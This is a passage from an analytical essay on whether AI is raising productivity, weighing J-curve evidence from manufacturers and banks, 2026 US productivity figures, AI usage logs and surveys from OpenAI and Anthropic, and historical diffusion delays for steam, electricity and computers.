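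How long the dip lasts is unknown. McElheran and colleagues do not know the year each firm adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they could not find when the gains overtake the losses. They also had to leave out firms that closed before 2021. If adopting AI contributed to some of those closures, the survivors' recovery looks better than the typical adopter's.

A firm's age made a large difference. The estimates imply that firms younger than about 13 years gained productivity from AI between 2012 and 2017, with no early loss. Over the next four years, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 per cent more growth in output per worker at a firm one year old, but only 0.3 per cent at a firm 25 years old. Firms with growth strategies may have lost less because they could spread the cost of AI over growing sales. According to MIT Sloan, the strongest gains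 went to firms that had already digitised their operations.

A loss at one plant can also come with gains at others in the same company. In companies with several sites, plants without AI had about 40 per cent higher output per worker if sister plants used it. That figure comes from the same kind of method as the 44 per cent loss and needs the same caution, but it suggests that studying plants one at a time exaggerates the loss to the whole company.

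### Generative AI in American banks

Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, looked for a similar early loss in American banks after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Kikuchi used data on 809 banking companies from 2018 to 2025 and counted a bank as an adopter once it first mentioned AI in its regulatory filings. Kikuchi compared adopters with a weighted average of banks that had never mentioned AI, choosing the weights so that the two groups had similar records before 2023.

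At banks that adopted AI, return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) fell by 4.28 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The decline was 5.17 points at smaller banks and 1.29 at larger ones. Kikuchi interprets the declines as the cost of implementing AI and expects returns to recover, following a J-curve.

The evidence for this is weak. The main comparison covers only ten adopters, six of them smaller banks. The terms counted as mentions of AI included "digital transformation" and "robo-advisor", which banks were using long before ChatGPT. The comparison also measures profit rather than productivity, and it may have been affected by rising interest rates and the failure of several American regional banks that followed in the spring of 2023.

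The estimated cost is also implausibly large. Average return on equity in the sample was 10.8 per cent, so adopters would have lost about 40 per cent of a typical bank's profits. For the median bank, with assets of $5.8 billion, the estimated fall in return on assets would amount to about $27 million a year, a great deal to spend on a technology that had only just come out.

The timing also doesn't fit a cost of adoption. Adopters' profits were already falling behind in the quarters before the banks first mentioned AI, and improved in the quarter when they did. Kikuchi suggests that the banks were paying for preparations. This is possible, but the study's own test of its method required no difference between adopters and other banks before adoption. Kikuchi had also predicted that large banks would lose more, because their old systems are more complicated. When small banks lost more, Kikuchi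 attributed this to economies of scale and still presented the result as part of a J-curve.

### American productivity growth in 2026

National productivity growth has recently been strong. It might have been disappointing if firms across the economy had been investing heavily in reorganisation. The table combines the latest official figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), with first estimates from two Newsroom America reports, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) and one on the second quarter. Productivity is output per hour, and the quarterly figures are annual rates.

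| Period | Businesses outside farming | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026, first estimate | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Third quarter of 2026, first estimate | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026, revised | 4.9% | −0.5% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026, revised | 2.4% | −0.1% |
| Yearly average since late 2019 | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Yearly average, late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Yearly average since 1947 | 2.2% | — |

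Productivity growth in the latest quarter was the strongest in six years, but the figure is an annual rate, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year. Productivity rose by about 1.2 per cent in the quarter itself, half of the growth over the whole year. A revision a month after the first estimate also raised the annual rate by 1.3 points, so it would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from it.

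Longer averages are more informative. Productivity has grown noticeably faster since 2019 than in the previous twelve years, but growth in those years was unusually slow. Growth since 2019 is close to the average since 1947. If AI has transformed the economy's productivity, the change is not yet visible in these figures.

AI could still be responsible for some of the improvement. Growth over the last year was 0.9 points above the 2007–2019 average. If workers who use AI account for 30 per cent of all hours, they could have produced the whole difference by saving 3 per cent more of their time than the year before, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week, provided that their employers turned that time into extra output. This is quite plausible. The weakness in manufacturing also fits, because generative AI is more useful in offices than on production lines. But other causes could have raised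 productivity outside manufacturing.

One of them is the business cycle. In the third quarter, output rose while total hours worked did not change. Employers often meet rising demand with existing staff until they are confident enough to hire, and productivity growth slows once they do. The last quarter with growth this fast was the third quarter of 2020, when businesses were reopening after the first pandemic lockdowns, and few people would attribute that growth to a new technology. If hours pick up over the next year and productivity growth drops back towards 1.5 per cent, the business cycle will look like the better explanation.

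Investment in data centres could also raise output per hour without making anyone else more efficient. A data centre produces computing services with very few workers, so average output per hour rises as the industry grows. Output per hour also rises when workers have more equipment. If capital's share of income is one third, 3 per cent more capital per hour would account for one percentage point of the year's 2.4 per cent growth. The quarterly release does not separate this effect from growth in total factor productivity, so it doesn't show how much growth came from buying equipment and how much from using it better.

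These explanations are compatible, and hidden investment complicates all of them. The official figure of 2.4 per cent doesn't show whether firms are putting more and more effort into reorganising around AI, in which case true productivity is growing faster, or are already benefiting from earlier efforts, in which case it is growing more slowly.

### What would count against the J-curve

The main objection to the J-curve is that its supporters can explain weak productivity as a sign that firms are investing and strong productivity as a sign that the investment is paying off. The accounts do not record this investment, so they cannot be used to check either explanation. Kikuchi's banks show how easily the J-curve can be made to fit results that seem to count against it.

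Intangible investment can explain only so much weak productivity growth, however, because it lowers measured growth only while it is rising as a share of output. If firms raise their unrecorded spending on reorganisation from 1 per cent of output to 2 per cent the next year, measured growth that year is about one percentage point too low. If spending then stays at 2 per cent, it no longer lowers measured growth. To lower measured growth by one point every year for five years, firms would have to spend another 1 per cent of output each year, until they were spending an extra 5 per cent. They would need to spend even more than that, because the earlier investments would by then be raising measured output.

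Spending on that scale would be easy to see, even if accountants don't count it as capital. Firms would be sending far more people on training courses, hiring consultants and moving experienced staff from their usual jobs to redesign projects. Researchers could survey employees about how many hours they spend on such work. If the hours are few, or have stopped rising, hidden investment can't explain continued weak growth.

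The dip should also be deepest where firms reorganise most. A company that only buys its staff a chatbot subscription builds little intangible capital, so it should lose little output at first and gain little later. If such companies did as badly as those that rebuilt whole departments, the losses would have some other cause, such as poor software. The finding that young manufacturers had no early loss fits this prediction, since they had less to reorganise, but it would also fit if young firms are better at using new technology.

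A late surge in productivity would not prove the J-curve right, because it could also happen without hidden investment if AI became reliable enough for firms to automate several consecutive steps. In that case, productivity should stay roughly flat before it rises, whereas on a J-curve it should first fall below that of similar firms. Forecasters would need data from before the surge to tell the difference.

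The most direct evidence against the J-curve would be early adopters whose productivity never recovers. Anyone who attributes a dip to investment should therefore say in advance how long it will last. Manufacturers that were using AI by 2017 have now had at least nine years to recover. If they are still no more productive than similar firms that waited, their early losses were mostly not an investment in later productivity.

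## Whether AI in use today mostly does existing tasks

Productivity statistics reveal little about whether firms are reorganising around AI or doing the same work slightly faster. Records of what people ask AI systems to do are more direct evidence. They suggest that in 2026 most office workers used AI mainly for tasks they already did, such as writing documents and answering messages. Software developers had reorganised their work more, and the staff of AI companies more still.

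### How to tell the phases apart

Suppose an insurer gives its claims department an AI system. Staff might use it to draft the letters they already write, which is an existing task. They might also start sending every customer a full explanation of how the insurer worked out the payment, a new task that nobody had time for before. The insurer might then change the jobs and the process by having one person handle each claim from start to finish, instead of four. It might also sell a new product, such as cover for a single afternoon, that would have cost too much to administer with human staff.

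Drafting letters belongs to the substitution phase, while the redrawn process and the new product belong to the innovation phase. The explanations are a new use, so they are an early sign of the innovation phase, but the insurer can add them without reorganising anything.

An AI company's logs would record the drafting of the old letters and the new explanations in much the same way, because a log doesn't show whether anyone did the task before. To find out, researchers have to ask the staff or compare their work before and after the firm adopted AI. Changes to jobs show up in job titles, transfers and hiring, and new products show up in what the firm sells. AI companies have little of this information about their customers.

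Knowing whether people use AI for augmentation or automation doesn't answer the question either, because the insurer could automate its letters completely and leave the rest of the department unchanged.

### What office workers ask for

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines how people were using ChatGPT Enterprise six months after their organisation adopted it. ChatGPT Enterprise is the version of OpenAI's chatbot that an organisation buys and manages for its staff. The sample of workers covers 1,764 organisations and 17.4 million messages. For 973 of the organisations, an automated classifier also sorted 8.7 million messages into 60 kinds of task.

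More than half of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week asked for help with documentation or technical writing, and nearly half with technical digital work. Many also used it to draft messages, look up facts or get an overview of a topic. The most common tasks were similar in every major industry. People in finance were more likely to ask about tax and financial matters, but industries differed less when measured by messages instead of users.

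We would expect this if people mostly use AI for the reading and writing that every office job involves. The evidence is only suggestive, because the labels describe a message, not the process it belongs to. A message about planning could be part of a complete redesign of that process. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not measure finished work, productivity or changes in how organisations operate.

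The heaviest users were people early in their careers, who sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same firm. Executives sent fewer than average. Junior staff can speed up their own tasks, but they seldom have the authority to redesign a process that involves other departments.

The amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced rose sevenfold from June 2025 to March 2026. A roughly fourfold increase among organisations that were already customers in June 2025 accounted for about half of that growth. Use accelerated in early 2026 among both old and new customers. If the main cause had been firms gradually learning what to do with AI, the acceleration should have come at different times, depending on how long each firm had been using it. Chatterji and colleagues think that developments affecting all customers were at least partly responsible, and better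 models are an obvious candidate.

The measure of growth is output tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model generates. Longer answers increase the count even if people ask for nothing new.

Anthropic publishes similar records in its Economic Index. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) classifies a conversation as automated if the user gives Claude a task with little further input, or only sends back corrections. This definition is broader than one that counts only steps no person does or checks, because someone who asks for a translation may still read every line.

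In September 2025 Anthropic reported that automation made up 77 per cent of business use through its API, the connection through which a company's own software can call Claude, and about half of use on the Claude.ai website. The business figure shows that many companies were willing to hand over complete tasks, but an automated task, such as sorting invoices, may be one step in an otherwise unchanged workflow.

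The June 2026 edition also records what people got from their conversations. In work conversations, the most common results were things that offices produced long before AI. Documents and reports were the main result in 20 per cent of these conversations, followed by explanations (9 per cent), email drafts (7 per cent), and analyses and summaries (6 per cent).

People delegate more when they use a tool designed for it. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude had 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code, a tool for longer tasks, than in ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work. The difference was smaller but still present when both used the same model. About two thirds of the 0.37-point difference came from people handing over more of the same kinds of task. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median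 Claude Code session that did so took a single instruction. This is a large change in how people do an existing task.

Logs also record attempts, which may fail. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports on an analysis of two million conversations and API records from November 2025, in which Claude succeeded less often on more complex tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so those success rates are out of date. But logs still can't show whether the person who asked for a report found it good enough to use.

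### From chat to agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, for example by opening files, running programs and correcting its own errors. Because it can take over a larger piece of work than a chatbot, it gives firms more reason to reorganise. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies Codex, an agent that OpenAI designed for programming but people now also use for documents and data. Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026.

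The table compares people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an organisation, and OpenAI's staff. The figures are for the weeks before 11 June 2026.

| Group | Share of ChatGPT and Codex users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens | Codex users who ran at least two agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | under 1% | 16.5% | 36.1% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% | 32.6% |
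| OpenAI staff | nearly all | 99.8% | 89.3% |

At organisations outside OpenAI, Codex produced almost two thirds of the text, but only about one person in six used it. The average Codex user therefore generated about ten times as much text with it as the average user generated with ChatGPT. Agents like Codex write a lot of text that nobody needs to read, including code they later replace, so Codex's share of the text probably exaggerates its share of useful work.

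The gap is just as wide within professions. Codex accounted for 88.3 per cent of all the text that engineers generated at these organisations, but only 26.8 per cent of the average engineer's. Among legal staff, the figures were 17.6 and 1.9 per cent. A minority of very heavy users produced most of the engineers' text, so a forecaster who looked only at totals would wrongly conclude that most engineers had moved to agents.

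Running several agents at once is a better sign that someone's work has changed, because the person has to assign tasks, follow progress and review results. At most about 6 per cent of organisational users ran at least two agents at once. This estimate multiplies the share who used Codex by the share of those Codex users who ran two or more. At OpenAI the figure was close to 90 per cent, and more than a quarter of Codex users there had five or more agents running at some point in the week.

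Even supervising several agents doesn't prove that work has been reorganised. An engineer could supervise five agents and still pass the code to the same tester, in the same weekly cycle, for the same product. Conversely, AT&T had to redesign its telephones and billing without giving anyone more machines to supervise. Johnston and colleagues recognise that their measures don't fully capture changes in how firms organise work.

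People are also giving Codex larger tasks. In December 2025, a classifier estimated that 2.1 per cent of individual users sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026 the share had reached 25.6 per cent. One such request in the month was enough for a user to count, so the share would rise if people used Codex more often. The classifier estimated the size of the task from the request, so these figures don't show whether Codex completed it.

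OpenAI's staff changed tools quickly. In functions such as law and recruiting, Codex produced almost none of the AI text in January 2026, about 20 per cent in early April and about 75 per cent within another month. Engineers had moved earlier and more gradually. Johnston and colleagues argue that adoption must depend on more than what the model can do, because people with access to similar tools used them so differently. They are probably right, although OpenAI's staff may also just be keener on AI than other people. The staff had no limits on use, received training from the company and worked close to the people building the product, so an insurer or a hospital may not change as quickly.

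Everyone who wrote the two OpenAI papers worked for the company as an employee or paid contractor. OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in showing growing use of their products, and outsiders cannot check the underlying messages. The figures are still useful because the companies can measure use precisely, and some of the results are unflattering, such as the very small share of individuals who use Codex. The companies' choice of which measures to publish is a greater reason for caution than possible counting errors.

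The customers are also unusually large. Among American public companies, the median adopter of ChatGPT Enterprise had revenue of $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, while the median non-adopter had revenue of $210 million and 424 employees. The logs therefore probably overstate AI use at a typical firm. They probably also understate total use at the firms they cover, because each AI company's logs exclude its customers' use of competing systems.

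### Why counts of users overstate depth

Surveys can reach people who don't use AI, whom usage logs miss. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) uses US Census data and separates a firm's decision to adopt AI from its later spread across departments and workers' tasks. Chatterji and colleagues consider it the closest study to theirs. They also cite surveys by Yotzov and colleagues and by Bick and colleagues among the studies which find that organisations keep discovering uses for AI after they first get access. The main drawback of surveys is that people may misremember how much they use AI, and a manager who answers for a whole firm may not know how much others use it.

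Measuring how many people use AI can give a very different picture from measuring how much they use it. Imagine a company with 100 employees who each work 40 hours a week. Fifty use AI for one hour a week each, and another five use it for 20 hours each. In a survey, 55 per cent of employees would say they used AI at work. Yet AI would be involved in only 150 of the company's 4,000 weekly hours, or less than 4 per cent, and five people would account for two thirds of those 150 hours. If AI saved a quarter of those hours, the company would save less than 1 per cent of its labour.

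The same gap appears in company earnings. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites a McKinsey survey in which more than 80 per cent of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings, though many respondents reported savings in particular departments. The survey predates the rapid growth of agents, so the share may be lower now. But the answers are consistent with many people saving a little time on existing tasks.

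An experiment by Dillon and colleagues (2025), summarised by Johnston and colleagues, is stronger evidence because it compared workers who received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing with others who did not. Workers with the tool saved meaningful time, particularly on email, but there was little sign that the number or type of tasks they did changed. We should expect this pattern in the substitution phase. However, the tool was less capable than the agents now on sale, and giving it to individual workers would not by itself change how their employers organised work.

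Anthropic's users report broader changes. In a survey that began in April 2026, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 people to records of how they used Claude. In their answers, 86 per cent said that AI had improved the speed of their work, 82 per cent its scope and 69 per cent its quality. The answers on scope are the most relevant here, because people who can take on a wider range of work may be doing things they could not do before. The survey also found that 27 per cent had saved money on services they would otherwise have bought, so some work may have moved from outside suppliers to the people who needed it.

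The survey covered committed users, since Anthropic left out people with fewer than five sessions over a few weeks. About 30 per cent of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of American workers. People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that some users have taken on new tasks, but weak evidence about the typical office.

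### How far software development has changed

Programmers can often check AI's code by running it, which makes it easier to delegate several steps at once. Anthropic reports that on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and its 2026 study of Claude Code. People who used Claude Code spent an average of 20 hours a week with it, which is much deeper use than sending ChatGPT a few messages.

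Workers began using AI for new tasks early on. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. Engineers said they were doing work outside their speciality and jobs they had previously neglected. For instance, a programmer who used to wait for a colleague to build the visible part of a website could now attempt it alone. Some engineers worried about losing the deeper skills they needed to supervise the AI.

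A later study of the same company, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found changes in jobs as well as tasks. It reports that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Anthropic produced more code per person, closed more sales and processed more contracts. But people could not keep up with the agents. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote.

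Employees responded by building ways to monitor the agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that meta-work rose from 10 to 22 per cent of employees' interactive sessions with Claude. The median employee spent 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier. Company growth and hiring in non-technical roles caused some of that increase, but meeting time also rose by 16 per cent among technical staff who did not manage anyone.

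Several changes at Anthropic belong to the innovation phase. Some jobs changed altogether. For example, one design team used to write short texts for the company's website, such as the greetings on Claude.ai. In spring 2026 it began using AI to write them, and its members moved on to writing instructions and tests for Claude. Employees who had been at Anthropic for at least a year were 50 per cent more likely to move between departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. Junior employees' share of posts in technical departments fell from 21 to 14 per cent.

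It is harder to say how much the company gained from them. The engineers' code commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program, increased fivefold in six months. But someone who works with agents may save changes more often, and more changes do not necessarily make a better product. Wilmers and colleagues found that the same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. That increase in output therefore did not come simply from hiring more productive people, but employees may have adopted the tools when they had more to do.

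Agents spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, but this does not necessarily mean that people are holding back the work. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent that waits overnight for an answer may cost the company almost nothing. The waiting would matter if it delayed something customers wanted, but the percentage does not show how often that happened.

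Johnston and colleagues summarise three 2026 papers from outside the AI companies that support a more modest version of the story. Sarkar found that agents shift programmers' work from typing code towards delegating it. Baumann and colleagues collected real sessions from open-source developers and found that users often had to correct the agent. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found that large gains on individual tasks increased finished output by less than expected because people still had to do later steps. If a team writes code five times faster but reviews it at the old speed, for example, it has reorganised only part of its workflow.

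Software development is therefore partly in the innovation phase. Programmers' daily work has changed at the leading companies, and some teams have new roles, but review and decisions about what to build still depend heavily on people. There is less evidence on new products. The clearest examples are startups that have built AI into what they sell, but the usage records don't show how many of their customers have changed their own work as a result.

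Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 American companies that use Claude. They said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), the companies ranged from law firms and hedge funds to manufacturers and trucking companies. The researchers chose them for variety, so the interviews can show that reorganisation is possible in many industries but not how many firms have attempted it. All of the companies were Anthropic's customers, and those with a success to describe may have been more willing to talk.

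### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

How AI is used today does not determine how large its eventual effect will be. Baily and colleagues ask whether generative AI will resemble the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope, each of which represents a different effect on productivity growth.

The light bulb made work safer and easier to see, so output per hour rose as more workplaces installed it. Once they all had it, the direct gain remained but productivity growth returned to its previous rate. The dynamo, a general-purpose technology, led to a series of further inventions, each of which brought its own gain. The microscope helped researchers make discoveries. Baily and colleagues call it an invention of a method of invention, which can raise productivity growth for much longer because it makes research more efficient.

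Some invented figures show how far apart these outcomes could be. Suppose a technology like the light bulb raises output per hour by 10 per cent as it spreads over ten years. Annual growth is about one percentage point higher for those ten years, then returns to normal. If the technology is more like the dynamo and prompts another innovation of the same size every ten years, the extra point of growth lasts as long as the innovations continue. A technology like the microscope might instead raise annual growth from 1.5 to 2 per cent. Output per hour would then be 10 per cent higher than without it after 20 years, the same gain as from the light bulb, and 22 per cent higher after 40 years. This assumes that the faster growth lasts, but if discoveries become steadily harder to make, a single improvement in research methods could raise growth only temporarily.

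Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has the characteristics of both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and an invention that aids research, like the microscope. They looked for evidence of wide use, continuing improvement and further inventions in patents, companies' calls with investors, and case studies in finance, health care, information and electricity generation. They expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity, but warn that firms have historically been slow to integrate such technologies.

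The usage records strongly support two parts of the case for the dynamo, that AI is spreading quickly and that it is still improving. They are much weaker evidence that it leads to further inventions. The field studies that Baily and colleagues list are also mostly about existing tasks. Call-centre workers became 14 per cent more productive with an AI assistant, and programmers finished a set task almost 56 per cent faster with an early coding tool. We would expect results like these whether AI turned out to resemble the light bulb or the dynamo. The changes at software companies and startups are better evidence for the dynamo, although they come from a small and unusual part of the economy.

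The comparison with the microscope depends on which parts of research AI speeds up. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a study of 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. Data analysis accounted for 33.7 per cent of Claude sessions and 48.1 per cent of Claude Code sessions, although Anthropic estimated that researchers spent 27.6 per cent of their time on it. The scientists in the study ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. If those tasks limit discovery, faster analysis will help less than its share of use suggests.

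AI's contributions to long-standing problems in mathematics show that it can also do the central part of research, at least in a field that needs no laboratory. A count of sessions would give such a result no more weight than a routine chart. Session counts are therefore particularly poor evidence about whether AI will resemble the microscope, because a few important discoveries could matter more than millions of ordinary uses.

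## Whether the delay will be shorter for AI

In 2026, most offices were still mainly using AI to replace older tools rather than to reorganise work. Productivity in American factories surged about three decades after the first practical industrial electric motors, and if AI follows the same course, its largest economic effects could be a generation away. But steam took longer than electricity, and computers may have taken less time, so some forecasters expect the delay to keep shrinking.

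### From steam to computers

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimated how many percentage points steam power then added to the yearly growth of British output per worker.

| Period | Stationary steam engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | — | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | — | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
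| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

For sixty years steam made almost no difference to national productivity growth. In 1830 British steam engines still supplied no more power than water wheels. Much of the delay came from waiting for better engines. Watt's design burned about 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. High-pressure engines eventually needed only 5, but textile mills could not run them economically until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s.

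Most of the gains from steam between 1830 and 1870 came from railways, a new use of the technology. Britain's first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened only in 1830. The steam engine therefore took generations to produce large gains, but railways, its most valuable new use, began to produce them within twenty years.

Crafts compares steam with American computers, software and telecommunications equipment, which added 0.68 points a year to productivity growth from 1974 to 1990 and 1.79 points from 1996 to 2001. Computers were already contributing more to growth than steam ever had when Solow and others were looking for their effects in the productivity statistics. American statisticians adjusted computer prices for quality, which explains part of the gap, but probably less than 0.2 points. Crafts suggests that the real puzzle is why people expected so much of computers so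 soon.

These estimates include the growing stock of equipment and the falling cost of providing it, but not any further gain from reorganising work. They are therefore weak evidence of how long the innovation phase took to begin.

Crafts puts the delay between invention and a major gain in productivity at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. The published version, Crafts (2004), dates steam's peak effect to about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, reasons that if computers are any guide, AI will affect productivity sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, also expects AI to spread faster than electricity, but guesses that it will add only half a percentage point a year to economic growth. The Future Skills Centre's *Artificial intelligence and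 employment* concludes that the rate of adoption is unlikely to differ much from past experience.

The delays for steam, electricity and computers can't support a forecast for AI, because there are only three of them and their starting dates are so uncertain. If steam took 80 years, electricity 40 and personal computers 23 (from the first one in 1973 to the pick-up in American productivity growth in 1996), AI might take 10 or 12 by extrapolation. But other starting dates are just as defensible. Electricity took only 27 years if the count starts with the alternating-current industrial motor of 1892, and computers took about 45 if it starts in the early 1950s, when businesses bought their first ones. The sequence is then 80, 27 and 45, which shows no trend. Steam's delay shrinks to about a decade if the count starts with the improved boiler.

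### Whether newer technologies spread faster

Larger samples exist for an earlier step, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average lag of 45 years. They inferred the year of adoption from the curve of use over time, which rises steeply just after a country adopts a technology and flattens later.

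In a 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn report that for each decade later a technology was invented, countries took 4.3 fewer years to adopt it. The delay shrank about as fast before 1950 as after, so digital technology did not start the trend. Their method often failed, however, and they discarded almost a third of their estimates because these implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention.

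In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the work to 31 technologies. They are economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
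| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The digital technologies spread quickly, but solar power and electric cars took about as long as those of the 1880s. The starting dates are again debatable. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although Americans were driving electric cars around 1900. The figure for 4G is also easier to reach than the others because it counts everyone within range of a network, whether or not they use it.

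The choice of technologies exaggerates the trend towards shorter lags. Fink and colleagues picked major technologies that are widely used in both rich and poor countries. A technology invented in 1830 could take 150 years to meet that condition and still enter the sample, but one invented in 1990 had only about 30 years, so the slow technologies of recent decades are missing. The sample also leaves out failures. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the Segway scooter, virtual reality and 3D printers as heavily promoted technologies that had more or less fizzled. This bias probably does not explain the whole trend, because lags were already shrinking among nineteenth-century technologies, which had plenty of time to spread.

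Comin and Hobijn accept that the trend towards shorter adoption delays cannot continue for ever. If the delay had kept falling in a straight line from the 14 years for personal computers, the average country would have adopted a 2022 technology seven years before it was invented.

The delay before first use has already almost disappeared for AI. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022 because it needed only the existing internet. But Fink and colleagues found that, among technologies invented before 1990, poorer countries adopted newer ones with shorter delays while falling further behind rich countries in how intensively they used them. A much shorter delay before first use therefore does not show that firms will reorganise any faster.

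### Slow users or missing capability

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades even if its capabilities keep improving quickly. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that deploying a product to millions of people takes no time, but that people's habits change slowly and organisations change more slowly still. Laws and shared systems can be the slowest to change because many parties have to agree. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

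Narayanan and Kapoor's most striking evidence is how few people used "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered these in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up parts of a workflow that were not holding it back, because earlier software had already made them quick. In law, they add, opposing sides may use the time AI saves to do more work against each other, which benefits nobody else.

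Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where errors can do serious harm. Their original essay, as Second Thoughts quotes it, gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals that had waited for independent results were right to do so. Misuse is an exception because, as they wrote in May 2026, an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI.

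In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the writer and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls explanations based on slow diffusion "cope". He borrows the AI researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants fit into an economy as soon as they arrive, so AI with the same abilities should too. Patel thinks AI would fit in even more easily than immigrants do, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up what other copies had learned there. He adds that employers can't be sure how good a human hire is, whereas every copy of a proven AI worker would be equally good.

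Firms would therefore buy such workers quickly. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, but AI companies were earning a tiny fraction of that when Patel wrote. Their revenue has grown fast since then but is still far smaller than those wages. Patel concludes that the models lack something, and thinks the main gap is learning on the job. A biologist told him that her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a new training programme for each laboratory's slides and for every other small task.

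The best reply to Patel is that an immigrant usually takes a job that already exists. The employer has a vacancy, a manager and a contract ready, and the law assigns responsibility for the new employee's mistakes. Even so, a foreign doctor often has to requalify before treating patients. AI has no licence to practise and nobody can sue it, so a firm must first decide who will answer for its work. If AI did fit into existing jobs as easily as a new recruit, it would speed up the substitution phase, but the firm would still have to work out how to reorganise.

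Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker if AI can do some of the adapting itself. People had to do all of it with past technologies, which could not learn how a firm worked, but AI might take on part of it. Their example of thinking models illustrates this. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which automatically selects when to think at length, use of thinking rose dramatically, although users had learned nothing new. A fault in the product had caused what looked like slow human behaviour. Similar changes could remove other barriers that now seem to depend on habit, but they could not speed up regulators' decisions.

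Part of the dispute is about when to start counting. Patel uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) only for AI that could completely automate 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. Such a system would already have learned to do much of the adapting. Patel expects AI to need another 5 to 10 years to learn on the job as well as humans do, and expects little delay after that. Someone who counts from strong performance on set tasks will name an earlier date for the capability and a longer delay. Suppose one forecaster expects the capability in 2027 and its main economic effect eight years later, while another expects the capability in 2033 and the effect two years later. Both forecasts put the effect in 2035. It would be a mistake to combine the later capability date with the longer delay, because the resulting date of 2041 would count the same learning twice.

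### The parts of the delay

Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, re-examined steam and electricity and again found large effects after substantial lags. The University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* reports three causes of the lags: the technology improved gradually, equipment became cheaper just as gradually, and organisational change took time. AI is improving and getting cheaper much faster than steam engines did. The pace of organisational change is harder to judge, because such change includes several kinds of work and AI can help with only some of them.

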